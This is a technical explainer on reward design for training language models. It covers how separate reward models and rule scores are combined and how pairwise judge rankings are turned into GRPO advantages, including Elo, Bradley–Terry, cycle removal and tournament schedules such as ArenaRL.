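The tildes mark scores after normalisation, which subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. This puts the two models' scores on a similar scale. If preference scores typically varied by 2 points and rule scores by 0.1, adding them without normalisation would give preferences 20 times as much influence. T is the number of tokens in the answer, and F is 1 if its format is invalid and 0 otherwise. The constant β is small, so long answers lose a little, while γ is large, so answers with an invalid format lose a lot.

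Sparrow could also write eight answers and show the user the best one. This step used a different combiner, which multiplied the scores:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar R_{\text{pref}}) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule},i}\right)^{1/n}$$

R̄ is the average preference score, so the first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that the answer would be preferred to one with that score. The second factor is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the answer follows each rule.

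When there are many rules, one serious violation can have little effect on the geometric mean. Suppose an answer certainly follows 22 of 23 rules but has a 1% chance of following the last. The geometric mean is 0.82. If this answer had more than a 61% chance of beating an average one, it would rank above an average answer that followed every rule.

Because the rewards were separate, the developers could test what each contributed. Training on preferences alone made people prefer Sparrow's answers more often, but it also increased rule-breaking. Adding either the rule reward or adversarial prompts to the training reduced rule-breaking, and using both gave the lowest rate.

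Separate models can share most of their layers. Sparrow's reward models and policy all came from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The developers left the first 64 layers unchanged, which let the models share them and saved memory.

*Llama 2* (2023) used separate scalar reward models for helpfulness and safety, two goals that can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Each model was more accurate on its own kind of comparison. On safety comparisons, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. The gaps were wider for pairs in which annotators had called one answer significantly better. On those pairs, the safety model led 94.3% to 89.9% on safety, and the helpfulness model led 80.7% to 64.6% on helpfulness.

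Llama 2's combiner uses the safety score if the developers have marked the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it uses the helpfulness score. A normaliser then rescales the chosen score. Using only one score stops a helpful tone from compensating for clearly unsafe content, but it creates a sudden jump at the threshold. If an answer to an unmarked prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises the combiner's output from 0.14 to 0.9 before rescaling.

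### Rules, attributes and rubrics

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, divide safety guidelines into simple statements that a language model can check, such as whether a refusal includes an apology or lectures the user. The combiner adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each φ is a result from these checks, usually a probability, and each w is a weight. Developers fit the weights to examples in which some answers should rank above others, using those rankings as training labels. If the guidelines change, they can revise the statements and refit the weights without collecting a large new set of human comparisons.

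The way a system asks about a rule affects the precision of the score. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) first asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for a score between 0 and 1, but the model usually returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then asked it whether the answer followed the rule and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These probabilities gave finer distinctions, but they fluctuated when the rule was irrelevant to the prompt, such as a rule on animal protection for a prompt about cybercrime.

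They solved this by adding a third option, "Irrelevant", and using P(Yes) − P(No) as the score. If the model gives "Irrelevant" a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, the score is 0, so the rule neither helps nor harms the answer. A clear violation scores close to −1. With P(Yes) alone, the irrelevant rule would score 0.05, almost the same as a violation.

ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, scores an answer on 19 attributes, including correctness and verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and chooses weights that add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the attribute scores after a correction for verbosity:

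$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

The weights g depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a mathematics question than in casual conversation. Developers train the attribute scores on ratings of individual answers and the weights on comparisons. They can see which attribute lowered a reward, but all 19 scores come from the same hidden state, so many of them can be wrong at once if that state represents an answer poorly.

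Rubric rewards, which became popular in 2025, use a separate list of criteria for each prompt. In a common version, a judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the combiner takes a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the question about the sky, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining that air scatters light, 3 for adding that blue light scatters more than red, and 1 for being brief. Answer A would earn all 9 points, for a reward of 1. The rambling answer, B, would earn 8, for a reward of 0.89. Answers C and D would each earn 1 point for brevity, for a reward of 0.11, although C is merely unhelpful and D is false. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric has no criterion for false claims.

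In another version, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives one overall grade. The judge can then consider how the criteria interact, but developers can't see how much each criterion contributed to the grade.

### What early systems did with Elo

Papers from around 2022 describe training without a tournament between the policy's answers, although the Elo passage in Hugging Face's 2022 post could suggest there was one.

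Anthropic used Elo to compare whole language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates into one Elo score per model. The paper deliberately keeps these Elo scores separate from the preference-model scores used for training. The training reward was the preference model's scalar output minus a small KL penalty.

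The researchers converted one scale to the other to check whether people liked the trained models as much as the preference model predicted. The models improved, but their Elo scores did not match the predictions.

Other papers call the reward itself an Elo score. *WebGPT* states that its reward "represents an Elo score", but this was the output of a scalar model. Sparrow's developers also used the term for their preference scores, which they included in the training reward. These were Bradley–Terry scores that the models computed for each answer without a tournament.

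In training rewards at the time, "Elo" therefore referred to scores learned from human comparisons. The tournament version appears three years after the Hugging Face post, in *Voting with the Graph*, where the system compares the policy's answers to one prompt in pairs and updates their Elo ratings until they settle.

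## How is a ranking of sampled answers converted into rewards?

A formula turns each answer's place in the ranking, or its record of wins, into a number. Several formulas are in use, but they all give the policy almost the same advantages if the judge's verdicts are consistent. Their results differ mainly when verdicts tie or contradict one another. This conversion happens when the policy's new answers are scored. Human rankings that serve as training labels are instead used in a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce loss.

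### The formulas

An answer's win share is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge compares every pair in a group of G answers, each answer has G − 1 comparisons:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i}{G-1}$$

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses win share as the reward for training an image generator. RRC (Wang and colleagues) multiplies the number of wins by 0.1, which is the same rule on a different scale.

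A rank reward uses only the final order. The best answer has rank 0 and the worst has rank G − 1:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}$$

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train agents, which are language models that plan and use tools over many steps. *RankBuffer* also spaces its rewards evenly, but from −1 to 1.

A third approach fits Elo or Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts. In *Voting with the Graph*, every answer starts with an Elo rating of 1,500. The program goes through the group's verdicts up to 100 times, updating the ratings with K = 32, and then applies min-max scaling:

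$$r_i = -1 + 2\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The highest rating becomes 1, the lowest becomes −1, and the others keep their relative spacing.

For the question about the sky, the judge ranked the answers A, B, C, D without contradicting itself. The table shows the rewards each formula produces from that ranking. The Elo figures are approximate.

| Rule | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantages |
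|---|---|---|
| Win share | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Rank reward from 0 to 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Rank reward from −1 to 1 | 1, 0.33, −0.33, −1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Elo with min-max scaling | 1, 0.31, −0.31, −1 | 1.35, 0.42, −0.42, −1.35 |

Win share and rank reward agree because, in a consistent ranking, each answer beats exactly the answers below it. Every ranking of four answers without ties therefore gives the same four advantages, whatever the answers are.

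### Why the units cancel

GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, so their units cancel. If a developer multiplies every reward by a positive constant b and adds c, the mean becomes b × mean + c and the standard deviation becomes b × std, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(b\,r_i + c) - (b\,\text{mean} + c)}{b\,\text{std}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

Min-max scaling multiplies and shifts the rewards within one group, so it doesn't change GRPO's advantages. It does matter for an algorithm that skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

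*RankBuffer* computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G. Four ranked answers then get advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. These are all 13% smaller in magnitude than they would be with G, which has much the same effect as slightly lowering the learning rate.

The reward per win also matters when a combiner adds another reward before standardisation. For policies that reason before answering, Wang and colleagues add 1 if the answer has the required format. With eight answers and 0.1 per win, the ranking contributes between 0 and 0.7, so a badly formatted answer always gets a lower total than a well formatted one. At 10 per win, a format error would lower the total by only a tenth of a win.

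This may explain why the trained policy did about equally well with rewards from 0.05 to 0.5 per win but got worse above 1. The paper suggests that large factors amplify noise and destabilise the standardisation, but the algebra above rules that out when the ranking reward is used alone. For runs that included the format reward, a simpler explanation is that the ranking reward was so much larger that the format reward had little effect.

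### Order preservation and margin awareness

Wang and colleagues want a reward to have two properties. Order preservation means that a better answer gets a higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality:

$$r_i - r_j \propto q_i - q_j$$

Here q is the answer's true quality, which nobody can observe. A reward with both properties would equal q multiplied by a positive constant and shifted, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from it as from q.

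Ranking mistakes do the most harm near the middle of the group, where the advantage changes sign. If the judge swaps the second and third of four answers, the better one gets −0.45 instead of 0.45, and training makes it less probable. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on training translation models, calls the gradients from such mistakes "adversarial". Swapping the first and second answers does less harm, since training still makes both more probable.

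If the judge is consistent, all the formulas preserve its ranking, but they can't recover the true order if that ranking is wrong. The margins between answers are harder to preserve. Suppose a scalar reward model scores another group of four answers 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The mean is 1.925 and the standard deviation is 1.78.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the rank |
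|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| Second | 1.0 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.9 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | −0.63 | −1.34 |

Training on the scores makes the second answer less likely, because its score is close to those of the two answers below it, while training on the ranking makes it more likely. Ranking also gives the second and fourth answers rewards that differ by 1.79, though their scores differ by only 0.2.

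If the verdicts are consistent, neighbours in the ranking always differ by exactly one win, whether the gap in quality is huge or trivial. Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins is margin-aware because a much better answer beats more competitors, but this is true only in the sense that more answers rank between it and the worse one.

Inconsistent verdicts can restore some of the missing information. Suppose the judge picks winners at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for scores of 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The first answer nearly always wins, while comparisons among the others are close to coin flips. Over many verdicts per pair, the answers win shares of 0.98, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31 of their comparisons. These shares give advantages of 1.73, −0.49, −0.58 and −0.67, almost the same as those from the scores.

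Taking a majority vote on each pair first, as RRC does, loses the margin, because a 5–3 vote and an 8–0 vote both count as one win. PairRanker's MaxLogits rule, which adds up the judge's confidence, keeps more of the margins.

A finer signal doesn't guarantee a better policy, though. Wang and colleagues compared two rewards that used the same number of judge calls. A policy trained on the judge's average probability that an answer beats a single reference answer had a 30.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, while a policy trained on each answer's number of wins against others in its group reached 36.4%. The averaged probabilities distinguish more levels, but they depend on a single reference answer, and the judge's stated probabilities cluster near 0 and 1.

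### Counting wins against anchors

In a second version of RRC, the judge compares each new answer with n anchors instead of with the rest of its group. The reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors the answer beats. This reward can reflect how much better one answer is than another even when every verdict is consistent, because the gap between two rewards depends on how many anchors lie between the answers.

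Suppose there are eight anchors and four new answers beat 7, 3, 3 and 2 of them. The advantages are 1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. The first answer is well ahead and the middle two tie, which a strict ranking could not show. The accuracy of this measurement depends on how well the anchors are spread across levels of quality. If they are bunched at one level, a small difference between answers near that level can change the win count by several, while a large difference elsewhere can leave it unchanged.

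Wang and colleagues generate the anchors in advance with a fixed reference policy. If the current policy wrote them, the anchors would improve along with it, and the same answer could earn a lower reward later in training. Fixed anchors keep an answer's reward stable, but its advantage still falls when the other answers in the group improve. Once all the policy's answers to a prompt beat every anchor, their rewards are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

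### Ranks or score sizes?

How the second answer in the table should be treated depends on what the scores mean. If the prompt is a math problem, the first answer may be correct and the other three wrong. Training should then make all three wrong answers less probable, as the scores imply, but a strict ranking would reinforce one of them.

If the scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences, the 5.0 could be inflated by a flaw in the model, such as a bias toward long lists. Ranking still rewards the first answer, but the size of the error doesn't affect the rewards for the other three.

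The limit is tighter in larger groups. Among G answers, the highest possible advantage from scores is √(G − 1), which occurs when one answer stands out and the others tie. The best answer in a strict ranking gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}}$$

With eight answers, these limits are 2.65 and 1.53. Ranking therefore gives less credit both to a truly exceptional answer and to one that the reward model has mistakenly scored highly.

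A developer can use ranks without a judge that compares answers. *GOPO* sorts a scalar reward model's scores and computes advantages from the positions, so any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the advantages the same. This includes the exponential that changed them under GRPO. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 175, before GRPO did. Its answers at that step won 52% of comparisons with those of the finished GRPO policy, so their quality was about the same.

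*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using the size of the scores for tasks with exact checks, such as mathematics and code, and only their ranks when a learned reward model scores subjective tasks, such as style or helpfulness. This is a sensible default, although ranks lose useful information when the reward model correctly scores one answer far above the rest.

### Answers that hardly differ

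As with GenRM's nearly identical scores, GRPO can turn tiny differences in reward into advantages as large as those from big differences. Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, the squared advantages average exactly 1, whether the answers are nearly identical or clearly differ in quality.

Zhang and colleagues found that this can turn a judge's random errors into training signal. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge that grades them separately may give them all scores between 0.8 and 0.9. In an example from their training runs, the grades of different answers varied about as much as repeated grades of the same answer, so noise probably made up much of the advantage.

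*Pref-GRPO* calls the result an "illusory advantage" and argues that the size of the update is proportional to 1/std. That would be true if the deviations from the mean stayed the same, but they shrink along with the standard deviation, so the update stays about the same size even when scores bunch together.

Both papers propose comparisons as the remedy. Win shares spread more widely than bunched grades, but standardisation also removes that difference, and a strict ranking of four near-identical answers still gives advantages up to 1.34. Ranking helps here only if the judge compares two similar answers more accurately than it grades them separately. *RankBuffer* shows that its rankings give distinct advantages where separate grades often cluster, but those advantages can still put the answers in the wrong order.

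Allowing ties helps in part. If the judge calls every pair a tie and each tie counts as half a win, all four win shares are 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from the group. But a single decisive verdict restores a full-sized update. If the judge prefers A to B and calls the other five pairs ties, the win shares of A, B, C and D are 0.67, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5, and their advantages are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only 0.17, −0.17, 0 and 0.

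RRC's code leaves no ties in the ranking. Each pair of answers gets eight votes, and a 4–4 split goes to the answer that comes first in the program's list, so an arbitrary choice can decide which answer gets the larger reward.

### An answer that wins every comparison

An answer that never loses has no finite Bradley–Terry score. If answer A beats B, C and D, whose scores are all 0, the probability of its three wins is

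$$\sigma(r_A)^3$$

This is 0.68 if A's score is 2, 0.95 if it is 4 and 0.9999 if it is 10. It never reaches 1, so a higher score always fits better. Likewise, a lower score always fits better for an answer that loses every comparison.

Scalar reward models avoid this problem by computing every score with one shared network. The problem returns whenever a system fits separate scores to one small group of answers at scoring time and the judge is consistent. A consistent judge puts the answers in a strict order, so one answer beats all the others.

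The Plackett–Luce program in *Voting with the Graph* updates each answer's strength by dividing its number of wins by a positive quantity, then uses the logarithm of the strength as the reward. An answer with no wins gets a strength of 0, so its reward is minus infinity. The group's mean reward is then minus infinity too, so the program needs a minimum strength to produce usable advantages.

A cap on the number of updates also keeps the ratings finite. In the Elo version, the ratings for a strict order are still moving apart after 100 passes and would continue to do so without the cap.

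Another solution is to add a prior, an assumption that extreme scores are unlikely. One simple prior gives each answer an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against an opponent whose score is fixed at 0. For four answers ranked without ties, the best-fitting scores are then 1.23, 0.38, −0.38 and −1.23, and the advantages are 1.35, 0.42, −0.42 and −1.35. These differ from the rank-based advantages by only a few hundredths.

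If the judge has compared every pair of answers once, fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the answers in the same order as win shares, even when the verdicts are inconsistent. This is because the fit makes each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins, and when every pair has been compared, an answer with more expected wins must have a higher score. Bradley–Terry scores have a clearer advantage when some comparisons are missing, because they account for which opponents each answer has faced.

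### Verdicts that form a cycle

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. No ranking agrees with all these preferences. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the win shares are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for D. Bradley–Terry scores would also tie A, B and C.

The tie is a reasonable summary of contradictory evidence, but it discards any difference in how strongly the judge preferred one answer to another. Kemeny aggregation chooses the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Here D must come last, but three orders of the other answers, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, each contradict one verdict, so counting verdicts alone doesn't determine which to choose.

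RRC breaks such ties by asking the judge several times and weighting each preference by its votes. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3, while D loses to each of them by 8 to 0.

| Order | Votes it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 + 1 + 5 = 6 |
| C, A, B, D | 3 + 0 + 7 = 10 |
| B, C, A, D | 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 |

The best order is A, B, C, D, even though C narrowly beat A in the vote between them. The number of votes an order agrees with and the number it contradicts always add up to the same total, so the order that contradicts the fewest votes also agrees with the most.

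A computer can check every possible order of four answers (24) or eight (40,320), but the number grows too fast for large groups. Wang and colleagues instead accept pairwise preferences one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skip any that would create a cycle. In this example, they accept A over B and B over C, which together imply A over C, so they discard the preference for C over A.

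Each answer's reward is then 0.1 for every answer ranked below it. This gives the usual advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes C less likely even though C beat the top answer by 5 votes to 3. Win shares would have given C the same positive advantage as A and B.

Removing this step slightly lowered the trained policy's scores on both benchmarks. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, its score fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

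### Removing the verdicts that cause cycles

*Voting with the Graph* measured how often cycles occur when a judge compares all pairs among four answers from *RewardBench 2*. The rate ranged from 5.0% of prompts for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that picked every winner by coin flip would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time, so these judges are mostly consistent. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

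The paper treats cycles as signs of random error and tries to remove the verdicts responsible. Its method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has four steps:

1. Draw a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and no arrow for a tie.
2. Build an order by moving answers without losses to the front and answers without wins to the back. If neither kind remains, take the answer with the most wins minus losses.
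3. Delete every arrow that contradicts this order.
4. Set each answer's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

In the cycle example, D goes last. A, B and C each have one win and one loss among themselves, so the program arbitrarily picks one of them to go first. If it picks A, the order is A, B, C, D, and the program deletes C's win over A. Unlike RRC, TCR doesn't turn the deleted win into a win for A. The rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −3, with advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. If the program had picked B first, B would have had the highest reward.

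The method works better when a mistake conflicts with many correct verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and wrongly prefers the worst of eight answers to the best. Each of the six answers in between forms a cycle with those two if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On average, the mistake creates about 3.8 cycles, while a correct verdict takes part in fewer than one.

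In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85.2% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. But the simulated judge was equally likely to err on every pair. Real judges probably make more mistakes on answers of similar quality, and wrongly swapping two answers next to each other in the ranking creates few cycles because no answer lies between them. Some cycles may reflect real preferences, as when answers have different strengths. The paper acknowledges that its method could delete valid verdicts in such cases.

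The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with each rule, using a 32-billion-parameter judge, and ran most comparisons five times. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, where the untrained policy scored 49.1. The standard deviation between runs of the same rule was typically about 1 point.

| Rule | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Judge ranks the whole group at once | 49.4 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 |
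| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 |
| Win share | 51.6 |
| Delete a random verdict in each cycle | 51.6 |
| Elo | 52.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| TCR | 52.9 |

Rank Centrality scores answers by how often a random walk through the graph visits them. The program printed in the paper moves the walk from winners to losers, which would favour the worst answers, so Rank Centrality's low score may be due to a mistake in the program.

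HodgeRank chooses scores whose differences come as close as possible, in squared error, to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If the judge has compared every pair and the scores add up to zero, the solution is

$$s_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{G}$$

This is win share on a different scale. The two rules give identical advantages, except perhaps in groups with ties, but their results differ by 0.9 points. TCR leads Elo by the same amount, so that lead could easily be chance.

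Repeating the experiment with four different judge prompts gave stronger evidence. TCR scored highest with all four, beating Elo by 0.4 to 2.3 points and win share by 0.8 to 1.7. It also led on Arena-Hard with a smaller policy and a different training algorithm, scoring 52.5, compared with 51.9 for win share and 50.9 for Elo. TCR probably helps a little, and computing it takes less than a millisecond per group.

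Changing the judge's instructions had an effect of similar size. The instructions were either to look for a clear winner or to declare a tie when in doubt. Switching from the first to the second reduced the rate of cycles from 6.7% to 2.3%. The judge's measured accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%, but the score of the policy trained on win shares rose from 50.6 to 51.6.

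## How many comparisons does a ranking need?

Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, whereas scoring each answer separately takes eight judge calls. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers, so 16 answers take 120 comparisons, and the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question would take 2,016. A system that ranks the policy's new answers at scoring time has to repeat this work for every prompt in every training step, but people who rank answers as training labels do it only once.

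Correcting for position raises the number of calls for eight answers to 56, because the judge has to read each pair in both orders. The order can affect the scores. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of creative-writing answers in both orders, and it gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time.

If the judge never contradicts itself, ranking eight answers doesn't require comparing all 28 pairs. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and 15 comparisons with two outcomes each can distinguish only 32,768 of them, so the minimum is 16. Finding the best answer takes only seven. But real judges make mistakes, and comparing more pairs lets correct verdicts outweigh wrong ones. The practical question is how many comparisons a system can skip before the trained policy gets worse.

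### Grades that bunch together

Pointwise scoring takes little compute, but a judge that grades answers one at a time may not separate them. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *QUEST*, where they trained agents to search the web and write research reports. Their judge marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). About half of the overall scores were close to the maximum, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones. They suspect the judge scored generously because it had no other report for comparison.

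Zhang and colleagues, who built ArenaRL, expect the problem to grow as the policy's answers become more alike. For example, if the answers' quality and the judge's random errors both follow bell curves of the same width, the scores put 25% of pairs in the wrong order. If quality varies only a third as much as the errors, the figure rises to 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues measured the judge's errors on only one training prompt, and only when it graded each answer separately. Their results don't show how often the judge would err when comparing those answers in pairs.

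### One anchor for the whole group

Comparing every other answer with a single anchor takes the fewest comparisons, seven for a group of eight. Jia and colleagues draw the anchor at random from the group. Their judge, a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, writes a critique of the two answers and then scores each from 0 to 10. An answer that outscores the anchor (in every vote, if there are several) gets an advantage of 1, and any other answer gets −1. The system uses these numbers directly, without GRPO's standardisation.

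A single draw gives a crude signal. Suppose the judge ranks eight answers consistently. If the anchor happens to be the second-best, one answer gets 1 and six get −1. If it is the seventh-best, six get 1 and one gets −1. The fourth-best answer gets 1 when the anchor is one of the four answers below it and −1 when it is one of the three above, so its average advantage is (4 − 3)/7, or 0.14. For any answer, the average over all possible anchors is

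$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{G-1} = 2w_i - 1$$

where wᵢ is the win share the answer would have if the judge compared every pair. On average, then, a random anchor gives the same reward as all pairs for a quarter of the comparisons. The price is extra noise on each prompt, some of which cancels over many prompts. Ties also pull the average down, because they count as −1.

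The noise seems to make the trained agent worse. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards on Open-Travel, a benchmark of 250 travel-planning requests. An agent's score is the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which two language-model graders prefer its work to a fixed baseline from a stronger model. Agents that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.8 when trained with a random anchor and 32.2 when trained with win shares from all pairs.

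An anchor from outside the group can also fail by being too strong. After giving up on pointwise grades, Xie and colleagues had a stronger teacher model write one report per task. The judge compared each of the policy's reports with the teacher's and gave it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training the policy's reports were consistently worse, so nearly all of them got 0. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

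They solved this by asking how close each report came. The judge reads the policy's report alongside a reference report and grades both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Weighted averages of the grades give a total J for each report, and the comparison score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{policy}}}{J_{\text{policy}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the policy's report and the reference are equally good. In training, scores of at least 0.5 earn a reward of 1, scores in three narrow bands just below 0.5 earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and scores under 0.425 earn 0. For example, if the reference has a total of 0.80 and two of the policy's reports have totals of 0.72 and 0.62, the reports score 0.47 and 0.44 and earn rewards of 0.5 and 0.25. Under the earlier rule, both would have counted as losses.

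A report whose total score is below about 74% of the reference's still earns nothing, and one that far surpasses the reference earns no more than one that equals it. Xie and colleagues also make up to a quarter of the final reward depend on whether cited web pages support the report's claims, so reports that equal or surpass the reference can still receive different rewards.

### ArenaRL's five schedules

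ArenaRL takes its anchor from the current policy, so the anchor improves as the policy does. The policy writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and this answer is the anchor. It samples the rest of the group at random. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the system adds up the two sets of scores. Zhang and colleagues tested five schedules for choosing the pairs:

- **Anchor-based ranking** compares every other answer with the anchor and ranks the group by the resulting scores. It can miss small differences between two sampled answers, because the judge never sees them together.
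- **A Swiss-system tournament**, familiar from chess, runs a fixed number of rounds in which answers with the same record meet. The total wins of an answer's opponents break ties.
- **Double elimination** starts from a random draw and removes an answer after its second loss.
- **Seeded single elimination** uses anchor-based ranking to seed the draw, then pairs the highest seed with the lowest and removes each loser. An answer's rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores from its comparisons break ties.
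- **All pairs**, or a round robin, ranks answers by win share.

Seeding matters because a knockout can remove good answers early. In a random draw of eight, the second-best answer meets the best before the final 43% of the time, even if the judge is always right. If they meet in the first round, the second-best answer can finish no higher than fifth. Its advantage then drops from 1.09 to −0.22 or lower, so training makes the model less likely to produce that answer.

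The table counts each comparison once, so judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. The scores come from policies trained with groups of eight.

| Schedule | Comparisons for 8 answers | Comparisons for 16 answers | Open-Travel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 15 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5 |
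| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9 |

Seeded single elimination came within 0.4 points of comparing all pairs, using half as many comparisons. Its 14 comparisons are too few to establish a complete order from wins and losses alone, so much of the lower half of the ranking must rest on the judge's scores. The policy apparently learned about as well without an exact order in that half.

The differences between schedules are less certain than their order in the table suggests. With 250 test requests, each score has a sampling error of about 3 points, so even the lead over double elimination could be chance. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of seeding, because it includes no single-elimination tournament with a random draw.

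Needing fewer comparisons is more useful if the developer then ranks more answers per prompt. A seeded tournament among 16 answers takes 30 comparisons, about as many as comparing all pairs among eight, and it raised the score to 41.8. A policy trained with only two answers per prompt scored 20.8. Larger groups probably help because they are more likely to contain a good plan for the policy to learn from, but the policy also has to write the extra answers.

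In the ArenaFlow experiments, judging 16 answers to each of eight prompts took 960 comparisons and 3.87 million tokens when all pairs were compared, and 240 comparisons and 1.52 million tokens with ArenaRL. ArenaRL reduced tokens by a smaller proportion than comparisons because its judge reads more text in each comparison. Training took 57 minutes with pointwise scores, 76 with ArenaRL and 122 with all pairs.

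### Comparing answers or reading the steps?

ArenaRL's main result is a score of 41.8 on Open-Travel, compared with 16.4 for GRPO with pointwise scores. The policy scored 16.4 before reinforcement learning, so training with pointwise rewards did not improve it.

But the pointwise judge graded only the agent's final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the steps that led to it, such as map searches. The benchmark's graders read those steps too, so ArenaRL trained its policy on something the test measured and the pointwise baseline left out.

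The later ArenaFlow experiments help separate the two effects because their all-pairs baseline compared only final answers. That baseline scored 32.2, which is 15.8 points above pointwise GRPO, while ArenaRL's full lead is 25.4 points. Comparing answers therefore seems to account for more than half of the lead, and the rest seems to come from the steps, the choice of schedule or differences between the two sets of runs.

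On Open-DeepResearch, a benchmark of research tasks from the same paper, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons with the baseline and pointwise GRPO won 25.2%. These figures count only the tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer. The gap in completion was larger, with valid answers on 99% of tasks for ArenaRL and 17% for pointwise GRPO. Agents that failed had often run out of room for text before finishing.

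One of the benchmark's two graders, Qwen3-Max, was also ArenaRL's training judge, so the policy might have learned that model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues checked the graders' verdicts against human ones and found 73.9% agreement. This is evidence that the graders are reliable in general, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for policies trained with one of them.

### Repeating the tournament

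A tournament can also make up for a bad draw by running again. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, applied this to research reports, with eight answers per prompt:

1. The system shuffles the answers and divides them into heats of two.
2. The judge picks the better answer in each heat, using criteria written for that prompt.
3. Each winner gets one point and advances, until one answer remains.
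4. The system repeats the tournament with new draws and adds up the points.
5. It scales the totals so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds 1 to any answer in the required format.

One tournament among eight answers takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls, so three tournaments take 21, compared with 28 for judging all pairs. Yang and colleagues rely on shuffling to limit position bias and don't judge each pair in both orders.

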